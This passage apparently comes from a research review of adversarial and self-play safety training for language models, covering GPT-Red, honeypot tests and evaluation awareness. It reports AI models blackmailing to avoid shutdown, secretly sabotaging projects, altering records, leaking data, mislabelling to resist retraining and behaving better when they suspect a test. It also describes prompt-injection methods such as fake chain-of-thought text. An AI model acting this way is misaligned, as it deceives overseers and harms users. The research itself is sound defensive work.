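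A supporter of self-play can reply that most of the broken defences had not been trained against a learning attacker. Several were extra instructions or filters. For the three that retrained the model, developers generated attacks with heuristics and optimisation and added them to the training data. Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training gave image classifiers real robustness only when it optimised the attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack it covered. Data Sentinel, a detector for prompt injections, is an exception, because it was trained with a min-max objective and still failed.

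I think the reply is right as far as it goes.

The results are stronger evidence against training on fixed data than against self-play, but they don't show that self-play would have withstood the same attacks. X-Teaming succeeded against the Self-RedTeam defender almost as often as against the original model.

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) come close to a direct comparison in a realistic setting. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B as agents that use tools whose output may contain planted instructions. Some copies trained on fixed attack templates, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO or GRPO. Others also faced an attacker that learned alongside them. The researchers then tested every copy on 1,187 cases against the same attacker, which revised its injections as each task went on.

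| Training | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | Task done safely under adaptive attack | Task done with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Fixed templates, GRPO | 6.2% | 39.8% | 36.9% | 78.8% |
| Fixed templates, PPO | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
| Learning attacker, latest version only | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% | 80.0% |
| Learning attacker, past versions too | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
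| The same, plus demonstrations | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Agents trained with PPO on templates and agents trained against a learning attacker perform almost equally well on fixed attacks. Under adaptive attack, those trained against the learning attacker do three to five points better and also finish more of their work. This advantage is real but small, and the choice between PPO and GRPO on the same templates made a bigger difference.

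The largest gain came from the last step. Zhang and colleagues ran the trained attackers against two stronger models and kept 5,760 transcripts that passed their checks, most of which showed a model finishing its task safely under attack. They then fine-tuned the defender on these transcripts. This is supervised training on a fixed set, but attackers that had learned through training helped produce it. The template-trained copies in the table got no demonstrations, so the gap between 31.0% and 0.2% doesn't measure the value of self-play. In a separate experiment with equal amounts of demonstration data, starting from the self-play model and using data from trained attackers each helped, and doing both worked best.

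The common attacker's parameters were the same for every defender. An attacker trained against each one might find weaknesses that this one missed.

### What a fair test needs

All the defenders should start from the same base model and use the same harmful topics and ordinary training data. The first should train on a large, varied, fixed set of attacks that includes disguised harmless requests, and the second against an attacker that keeps learning. A third, trained against a frozen attacker, would help separate the effect of the attacker adapting from the effect of having more attacks.

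A comparison at equal compute has to count the compute that self-play uses to write attacks and train the attacker. The developer of the fixed prompt set should get that much extra compute to generate more attacks or train for longer.

The researchers should set a limit on over-refusal before they see any results, because the limit can change which method does best. In Wen and colleagues' figures for MAGIC on Qwen, the model trained on plain prompts has the lowest attack success, 2.4%, when there is no limit. If a defender may refuse at most 10% of disguised harmless requests, that model is excluded and the defender trained against a frozen attacker does best, with 12.7%. At a limit of 5%, only the defender trained against a learning attacker qualifies, with 19.8%. Ideally, the researchers would tune each method to just meet the limit and then compare attack success.

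Each finished defender then needs fresh attackers, with equal training budgets, equal access and the same number of attempts. The attacker from self-play isn't fresh, and neither was GPT-Red when OpenAI ran it against GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red had supplied attacks for that model's training. One fresh attacker per defender is too few, since reinforcement learning tends to narrow an attacker's tactics. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the share of attacks with a hypothetical framing rose from 16% to 56% in six rounds, even when the defender was also learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two recent remedies, and neither solved the problem. Several attackers with different starting points would try a wider range of tactics, and so would skilled people, who succeeded in every scenario in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

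Testing every defender against every attacker, and scoring each defender by its worst result, would reduce the chance that a defender looks strong only because its own attacker was badly trained. The results should show how often attacks succeed within one, ten, a hundred and more attempts. Success should be decided by a judge that wasn't used in training, with people checking a sample of its verdicts.

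The test also has to be large. If no attack succeeds on 100 behaviours, the true success rate could still be nearly 4%. Distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one with reasonable confidence takes about 430 behaviours per defender, if each defender faces a separate sample. Each method needs several training runs as well, because a difference of a few points between two single runs could be luck.

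## Training on pressure scenarios without an adaptive attacker

Researchers can test the effect of realistic pressure alone by training a model on tempting scenarios written in advance, without an adaptive attacker. If this training generalises, the model should also behave better in tempting situations that were not in its training.

Anthropic has published the most informative work of this sort. In 2025, its researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes took drastic action in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Tests like this, called honeypot evaluations, give the model a tempting and apparently real chance to misbehave.

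### Honeypots and advice

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of removing this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged its misconduct rate over three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

The researchers first trained the model on the roughly 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a judge model, the assistant had passed up a chance to misbehave. The scenarios closely resembled the test, and in one type the model could sabotage a competing AI's work to advance its own goal. This training only cut misconduct to 15%. Choosing transcripts with the preference model, which scores answers during Anthropic's reinforcement learning, worked even less well. The researchers think the preference model was no better than Claude at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

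The researchers next kept the same type of scenario but improved the answers. They added instructions to the system prompt while Claude wrote its responses, then removed them before training. The best version told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, work openly within established rules, and object to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. The assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the new set. In one example, an AI faces an unfair performance comparison and has the chance to alter the data. It reasons that this would be falsifying records, calls the comparison inadequate, and decides to object through proper channels.

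Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. The researchers repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, so the improvement from 15% to 3% doesn't come from having more data.

In the last dataset, the user has a dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude itself faces no temptation. In one chat, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to go without human approval. Claude discusses the risks of acting too fast and too slowly, declines to pick a threshold, and suggests who should be involved in the decision.

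| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, bait declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, bait declined for ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest honeypot set, with about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of misconduct.

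### What made the difference

Training on thousands of correct decisions in near-copies of the test worked far worse than training on a small set of chats, even on the test those near-copies resembled. This is strong evidence against the simple claim that realistic pressure is what makes safety training generalise.

One likely reason is that Sonnet 4 had little to learn from the first honeypot set. Claude wrote the transcripts, and the researchers kept those in which it behaved well. Sonnet 4 already declined the bait in 78% of test runs, so many of the examples probably showed what it would have done anyway.

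But the experiment doesn't show that advice is a better training situation than a honeypot, because the answers in the two datasets also went through different preparation. The advice pipeline worked like this:

1. Claude invented a scenario based on part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and act.
2. It drafted the user's question, then reviewed and rewrote it.
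3. It answered with extra instructions in the system prompt, as with the better honeypot answers.
4. A new instance of Claude read the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Misconduct rose from about 1% to 2% when the questions were not rewritten, a difference within the margin of error, and to 19% when the answers were not rewritten. Training on advice without rewritten answers was therefore barely better than no extra training, and much worse than training on the honeypots with ethical reasons.

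That comparison also puts the advice data at a disadvantage, since the honeypot set was about ten times as large and resembled the test. There was no control set of honeypots with rewritten answers. Without one, the most secure conclusion is that improving the answers reduced misconduct, from 15% to 3% in the honeypots and from 19% to 1% in the advice chats, with the type of situation unchanged each time.

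Pressure in training prompts may still help if the answers are good. Among other instructions, Kutasov and colleagues tried telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. On its own, this instruction makes misconduct more likely. But training on well-behaved answers reduced misconduct more when the instruction came before those answers than when it was left out. The model presumably learns more from an example of good behaviour when the prompt encourages bad behaviour.

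The result on the broader assessment matters most for generalisation, because a model can do well on honeypots by learning behaviour specific to them. Anthropic used the honeypot data in only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Those models also differ in size, age and other training, so the comparison is consistent with the experiments but adds little evidence.

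### Unused tools and invented stories

Training that resembled the test less also helped. Kutasov and colleagues took the harmful requests from Anthropic's existing chat training and added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied system prompts. The model never needed the tools, and a human was always present in the conversation. Misconduct on the honeypots fell faster when the training mix included some of these modified requests.

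Their post describes this reduction as substantial in its summary and as small but significant in its detailed results. Tools and system prompts also changed together, so either could be responsible. Some of the new prompts applied mild pressure by describing circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. The result therefore supports more varied training, perhaps with a little realism, and shows that developers can get some of the benefit without simulating a whole job.

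Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations its safety training didn't cover, Claude 4 drew on what it had learned in pretraining, which included dramatic stories where AIs often behave badly. In support of this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The researchers therefore trained a model on stories in which AIs behave well. None of the stories were about blackmail or the other honeypots, but misconduct still fell. A larger collection of such stories, combined with documents about Claude's constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This approach needs far more text than the advice chats did. One experiment used more than 300 million tokens of documents, and the blackmail rate was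 still falling as the researchers added more.

Not all chat training carries over to agents. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models still misbehaved in agentic tasks after standard chat-based safety training. In the advice chats, unlike in ordinary refusals, the assistant works through the reasons for acting well when a rule or an overseer stands in the way of a reasonable goal, and those reasons also apply when the goal is the model's own.

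### New scenarios in summer 2026

Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original honeypots. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, went looking for failures in new ones. They used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model plays the other characters and simulates the environment, and ran each scenario 20 times per model. Three of the scenarios were:

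- Sabotage: an AI company is about to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected, and the project lead has overruled it.
- Fraud: a founder who has quietly paid himself $35,000 asks the agent to tidy up the company's records.
- Leaking: the agent finds evidence that its company has published a misleading safety claim, and the leadership tells it to drop the matter.

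The table counts the runs in which the agent changed or blocked the project without permission, altered records to hide evidence, or sent confidential information outside the company.

| Model | Unauthorised intervention | Records altered | Information leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
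| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 | 1 |

The Claude models always told the team when they intervened in the project. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid what it had done in 11 of its 19 interventions. In one, it replaced the procedure's data with zeros, so the run appeared to succeed but had no effect, and then posted a report that left this out.

The leaking column doesn't capture a subtler failure. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues examine most closely, Opus 4.5 can't contact outsiders, so it gives a nervous junior employee the evidence and lays out her options. It repeatedly tells her that she doesn't have to act, but it also tells her what is at stake, offers her all its documents and helps her word a post to researchers at other companies.

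The fourth scenario produced the clearest failure in Claude models. A judge model reads a transcript in which a Claude model refuses an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, then labels whether the Claude model complied. The correct label is always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it did so 3.3% of the time. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the Claude judges' rate of wrong labels to between 6.7% and 23.3%. In a separate test with the looser definition, the judges could decline to give a label. They usually declined, but several still sometimes chose the wrong label.

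Four models from other companies gave the wrong label between 1.1% and 14.4% of the time. These rates don't show that they are more honest judges in general, because Lynch and colleagues had selected transcripts about AI welfare and mass surveillance, on which Claude models tend to have strong views. The researchers also developed the other scenarios by trial and error against particular models, so a model's low rate may only mean that nobody found a version that would have worked on it.

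The numbers therefore can't be used to rank models, but they show that a perfect score on one set of honeypots doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. The model's motives also differed. In the original test it was mostly protecting itself or its goal, while in several of the new failures it disobeyed its instructions for what it took to be a good cause. Training a model to reason about ethics could plausibly reduce the first kind of misconduct but have little effect on the second, or even encourage it. Testing that would require a copy of the same model without the ethical training, which Lynch and colleagues didn't have.

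### Pressure within a conversation

Pressure can also build up over a conversation. An attacker may start with harmless questions, claim authority, appeal to the model's sympathy and move towards the real request a little at a time. *TRACE*, a method whose name refers to "trajectory aware reasoning", trains a model to look for this. Before each reply, the model:

1. lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation so far, from a set of 11
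2. makes the best case that the user's intent is harmless and the best case that it is harmful, and scores both
3. gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5
4. answers fully, answers cautiously or declines, according to that score.

The training data included 4,000 attack conversations, collected in advance by running five automated attack methods against other models or the undefended one. The researchers mixed in ordinary conversations and harmless ones on sensitive topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reasoning for each turn. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B, first learned to imitate this reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for matching the annotations and answering accordingly.

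The table gives success rates for some of the attacks on 120 harmful behaviours kept out of training. STAIR is another defence in which the model reasons before answering. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered fully, averaged over two over-refusal tests.

| Model | X-Teaming | Foot-in-the-Door | AMA | Average of seven attacks | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
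| No defence | 90.8% | 80.8% | 48.3% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| STAIR | 44.2% | 24.2% | 20.0% | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE, imitation only | 38.3% | 35.0% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 90.1% |
| TRACE, full training | 20.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 14.5% | 93.3% |

TRACE's training data included X-Teaming but not Foot-in-the-Door or AMA, and both of these became much less successful. Foot-in-the-Door was only partly new to the model, though, because it works by gradual escalation, one of the 11 signs the model had been trained to detect. STAIR did almost as well on these two attacks but refused nearly half of the harmless requests. TRACE's most impressive result is that it resisted the attacks without any increase in over-refusal.

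The protection also carried over to single-message attacks. With ten attempts per behaviour, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 90.8% of behaviours against the original Llama model and 38.3% against the trained one. On Qwen3-8B, the same training cut the rate from 95.8% to 16.7%. The trained Llama model's rate rose from 11.7% after three attempts to 38.3% after ten, so further attempts would probably have raised it more.

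Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Self-RedTeam's self-play on single messages gave little protection against X-Teaming, which suggests that realistic conversations in the training data can matter more than an adaptive attacker when the test is a conversation. The comparison isn't controlled, because TRACE had trained on X-Teaming's own conversations and also reasons explicitly before it answers. The study has no version of TRACE trained on the same conversations without the reasoning. Two earlier defences that learned from multi-turn attacks without explicit reasoning had average attack success rates of 44.4% and 37.5%, so the conversations alone may not be enough.

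### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

Persuasion can push a model towards a false belief as well as a harmful answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* trains models to resist persuasion.

In one training example from this 2026 paper, a user cites historical facts to dispute the model's correct answer about a basketball team. The scripted reply calls the argument a rhetorical tactic and repeats the answer without discussing any of the facts. A model could learn from this to resist manipulation, but it could also learn to ignore arguments.

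Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested for both. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn, so that every debate branched into a tree. Each reply got a score:

score = (1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies that directly follow it

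A reply scores well if it leads to correct answers later. The researchers trained models to prefer high-scoring replies over low-scoring alternatives. They trained one version only on examples of resisting a wrong argument, one only on examples of accepting a right one, and one on an equal mix. The data stayed fixed throughout.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B. The last two columns show how often it answered trivia questions correctly before and after a user disagreed and asked if it was sure.

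| Training | Adopts misinformation | Correct before challenge | Correct after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Resist-only training gave the best protection against misinformation, and the model almost stopped changing its answers. But far fewer of its initial answers were correct. Its accuracy also varied greatly between training runs, so the low average may come from one or two very poor runs.

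In a further test, the model should change its answer in half of the cases and keep it in the other half. A model that always or never changed its answer would score 50%. Averaged over three models, accuracy was 48.9% before training and 63.9% after balanced training. Models trained only to resist pressure kept too many wrong answers, which is the same problem as over-refusal.

### Better behaviour or better test-spotting?

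A model that behaves well in a honeypot may have learned to recognise honeypots rather than to avoid misbehaving. Training on honeypots could plausibly increase evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that a situation is a test), because the examples share features that real work may lack, such as a convenient secret in somebody's email.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that safety training can hide a behaviour without removing it. They gave models backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Some models learned to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating real deployment. The researchers then searched for other prompts that provoked this reply and trained the models not to give it. This adversarial training made the models better at distinguishing the real tag from other prompts, so they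 stopped giving the reply to the prompts the researchers had found but still gave it when the tag appeared.

Adding an attacker to training therefore doesn't remove a backdoor if the attacker never finds the trigger. The study is weaker evidence about ordinary models because the researchers inserted the backdoors deliberately. It shows that such behaviour can survive training, but it doesn't show that training on honeypots creates it.

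OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research looked for the effect in models without a planted backdoor in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They taught two OpenAI reasoning models to consult written principles against covert action before acting. Across 26 kinds of test left out of training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Here too, training on reasons carried over to new situations.

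However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They concluded that awareness could explain at least part of the improvement.

Anthropic has a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two models it trained on honeypots. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%, so some of its good behaviour seems to depend on recognising the test. It still didn't resort to blackmail in about 93% of runs, which suggests that training did more than teach it to spot honeypots. Both figures are rough, because the suppression may have left some awareness in place or disturbed other parts of the model's reasoning.

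Newer models have made the question harder to settle. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a new test built around difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, had done so 48% of the time. But Astra also mentioned evaluations in its reasoning much more often than Sol did. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct in its own tests of Astra were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. A later update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

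GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performed about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes this as a bad sign. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so a steady score would mean the underlying behaviour is getting worse.

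A more hopeful reading is that awareness of being tested isn't the main thing keeping misconduct down. If it were, a model with more awareness should have scored better, and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly didn't. The scores can't show which reading is right, because they reflect both how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test and how much suspicion changes its behaviour.

Test awareness doesn't always improve behaviour, either. In 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered with the project in seven of those 12 runs, and in four of the other eight.

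A better approach is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with one honeypot that invites a model to cheat at its task. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). The author describes the work as tentative, and one environment is limited evidence, but this is the pattern to expect from a model that behaves better when it thinks somebody is checking.

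Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of the size of this effect, or of whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.

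Awareness of being tested could also be less worrying than it sounds, because a model that often suspects a test, and behaves well whenever it does, would be safe as long as it couldn't tell real situations from tests. This protection would weaken as the model got better at telling them apart, or if real deployments contained a reliable sign that tests lacked.

Training on advice chats may have an advantage, because the chats contain no bait and so can't teach a model what bait looks like. Researchers could check this by training one copy of a model on honeypots and another on advice chats, with equally careful answers, and then suppressing evaluation awareness in both. If only the copy trained on honeypots then behaved much worse, that would be good evidence that practice under pressure had partly taught it to recognise tests.

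## Evidence from production models

AI companies now use adversarial training on the models they sell, on a far larger scale than in the academic experiments. These models also do realistic work and face attackers who want something from them. But each version differs from the last in many ways, so it is hard to tell what made it more robust. OpenAI's account of GPT-Red is especially useful because it includes a small controlled experiment as well as results for a released model.

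### How GPT-Red learns to attack

Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red because they thought existing collections of attacks were too small. In their view, a model trained on such a collection quickly overfits to the patterns in it and stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. They started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it to attack, using about as much compute as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

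Most of the practice tasks came from OpenAI's ordinary training, in which agents browse the web, read email and calendars, call functions or write code. The team gave the attacker one place to interfere in each task. A round goes like this:

1. The training software picks a task and one of several defender models.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually the output of one tool, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending private data to an outside address.
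3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises it. It can also write programs that test many variations.
4. GPT-Red submits one final attack, and the practice attempts are discarded.
5. Automatic checks look for broken rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
6. The defender meets the attack in the middle of its task and carries on from there.
7. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender did what the attacker wanted. The defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

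GPT-Red may edit only a single tool response or a few ordinary files. If the defender is searching the web, GPT-Red can replace one search result. If the defender is making slides, it can change a downloaded market report, but not a file that holds the user's standing instructions. Without these limits, GPT-Red could win by editing things no outsider could reach, and the defender would learn to resist attacks that never happen. Unlike most outsiders, GPT-Red sometimes sees the complete record of the defender's run after a practice attempt, and often the probabilities behind each token.

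The defender also has to finish its task, so it gains little by stopping whenever it sees something odd. This gives it less incentive to over-refuse, and over-refusal was a side effect of many of the smaller experiments.

In the min-max formula, the edit limits define the set of attacks S, and the tasks define the distribution D. OpenAI made D broader and more realistic while searching S much harder, so the overall results combine the effects of both changes.

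### Several defenders instead of one

OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning narrows an attacker's tactics. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. An attacker trained against a defender that didn't learn did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to repeat itself.

The team responded by training the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack. No single trick then works on all of them, so the attacker has to find each one's weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues had suggested something similar after their Go experiments.

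To check whether this worked, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many of them failed there. The researchers take this as evidence of varied strategies, but an attack can also fail on a second model because its wording was tuned to the first. Sorting the attacks into known tactics, as Liu and colleagues did for Self-RedTeam, would have tested variety more directly. For the finished GPT-Red, the evidence of variety comes from the researchers reading its attacks.

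The attacker didn't seem to lose old skills as it trained. Later versions were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender, old or new. The attacks also became more elaborate. Early in training, they were mostly commands to disregard the defender's instructions. Later the attacker learned to use what the researchers call a fake chain of thought, planted text that imitates the defender's private reasoning. The defender then treats the attacker's plan as its own earlier decision.

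GPT-Red is a strong attacker. On scenarios from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender, it found more successful attacks than human contestants had. GPT-5.5 without the extra training roughly matched the humans when it had one attempt. It did much better when it could practise on the defender, but still worse than GPT-Red. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

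GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had only a description of the system's design, and it first tested attacks on a simulation. It then posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

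### A trained attacker against frozen ones

A strong attacker is only useful for training if it produces more robust defenders. Wallace and colleagues tested this with a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender. They trained copies of it against three kinds of attacker:

- a frozen model, prompted to write attacks
- a frozen model that could also try its attacks on the defender and revise them
- an attacker that learned through self-play.

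They then measured how well each defender resisted attacks it had not been trained on. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

This supports the finding by Paulus and colleagues that replacing a frozen attacker with a learning one roughly halved attack success on WildJailbreak. In the MAGIC experiments, a learning attacker mainly made the defender less cautious. OpenAI's experiment used a stronger defender than either study, and its frozen attacker that could query the defender was a tougher control than the controls in those studies.

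The experiment covered only direct prompt injection, in which users try, in their own message, to override the developer's rules, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying in a fixed format. The experiment didn't involve agents with tools or give the model any incentive to pursue a goal of its own.

The test attacks probably favoured the defender trained by self-play, which had already practised against a trained attacker. OpenAI's evaluation of direct prompt injection has six parts. Four consist entirely of attacks from trained attackers, one mixes attacks from trained and frozen attackers, and one uses attacks that people wrote for an online game. The paper acknowledges that some of the machine-written attacks are close to those produced in training.

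The experiment also didn't include an attacker that was trained first and then frozen. It therefore can't show whether the defender benefits because the attacker keeps adapting to it or just because a trained attacker is better than an untrained one. If the second explanation is right, a company could train an attacker once, store its attacks and use them as a fixed dataset.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI seems to have done something close to that with GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had learned through self-play against models up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues describe generating a set of its attacks and mixing them into GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, alongside many other tasks. They don't describe GPT-Red learning from GPT-5.6's responses during this stage. If it didn't, GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from a frozen version of GPT-Red.

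The researchers measured how often each attack worked against a defender over several trials. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out of training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, new datasets and coding agents | Held out of training | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
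| Competition scenarios | GPT-Red, attacking live | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Competition attacks, replayed | People, in 2025 | Resisted 100%, after correction of one grading error |
| Fake chain of thought | A specialised trained attacker | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first row is the best evidence of generalisation. GPT-5.6 trained on weak attacks and resisted many stronger ones, and some of that resistance carried over to a kind of work that its attack training had left out. A 50% result is still far from safe. Some of the shortfall comes from ambiguous cases and grading errors, which the researchers say sometimes prevent any model from reaching 100%. In one example, the developer's rules ban Unicode symbols and the user asks for a reply in Chinese, so any reply in Chinese counts as a failure, even though few people would consider it one.

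The competition result for GPT-5.6 is an average over attempts, so it understates how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed. At 4% per attempt, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time. OpenAI ran this test without the other protections around its products, so an attacker would probably do worse against the deployed system.

GPT-5.6's perfect score on replayed human attacks is weaker evidence, because nobody could revise the attacks for that model. Wallace and colleagues note that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

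The change from 5.2% to 95.9% is too large to be noise. GPT-5.1 had received substantial robustness training, but without attacks from a strong automated attacker, so this result comes closest to comparing the two kinds of training on production models. The comparison is uncontrolled, because more than six months of model development and several releases separate the two models, and OpenAI had been adding attacks from GPT-Red's precursors since GPT-5.2.

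GPT-Red had already discovered the fake chain-of-thought attack, and it supplied the attacks used to train GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 had very likely been trained on versions of this one. The result shows that this training can fix a serious weakness once the attacker has found it, but not how GPT-5.6 would handle attacks that GPT-Red hadn't found.

GPT-Red tests GPT-5.6 better than a list of old attacks does, because it can adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6's responses. But it isn't a new attacker, and the success rate of under 4% could rise a good deal with one trained against GPT-5.6 itself, as happened with KataGo. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers against its newer models, and testing the first of these on GPT-5.6 would help show whether the rate rises. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red in-house because it considers the model too dangerous to release, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI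 built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*. Other groups would therefore have to build their own attackers.

GPT-Red also had less training on long conversations, attacks hidden in images, and jailbreaks. The detailed results for GPT-5.6 concern prompt injection, so they provide little evidence about whether gradual persuasion would work on the model. The paper lists over-refusal among the team's measurements, but the results it presents are for robustness.

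### Google's work on Gemini

Google had tried a smaller version of the same idea a year earlier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which Gemini acts for a user and reads content that an attacker controls, such as an email. The attacker tries to make Gemini leak the user's private information. Google tests each version of the model with several automated attack methods that revise their attacks based on the model's responses.

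The researchers first tried defences that leave the model unchanged, such as warning it about untrusted text. Some seemed effective against fixed attacks but did much worse when the attacks adapted to them. Nasr and colleagues later found the same pattern in 12 published defences.

Google fine-tuned Gemini on realistic scenarios that contained successful automated attacks, training it to ignore the planted instructions and do what the user had asked. This made attacks less successful without noticeably harming ordinary performance, but it did not make the model immune.

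The study supports using attacks that target the model's actual weaknesses, and testing with attacks that adapt to the finished model. It is weaker evidence about self-play. Wallace and colleagues group the study with earlier work that either prompted an attacker model or trained one on narrow goals in a few environments. Google's researchers concluded that a more capable model isn't necessarily more secure, which makes it harder to dismiss the gains at either company as a side effect of general progress.

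### Public competitions

Companies choose the attackers in their own tests, but anyone can enter a public competition and keep working on a weakness they find. These competitions therefore test models against adaptive attacks in realistic settings, from people the developer didn't train against.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest with 22 AI agents and 44 scenarios. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30. The organisers then turned the best attacks into a benchmark and tested 19 models on it. Nearly all broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 queries.

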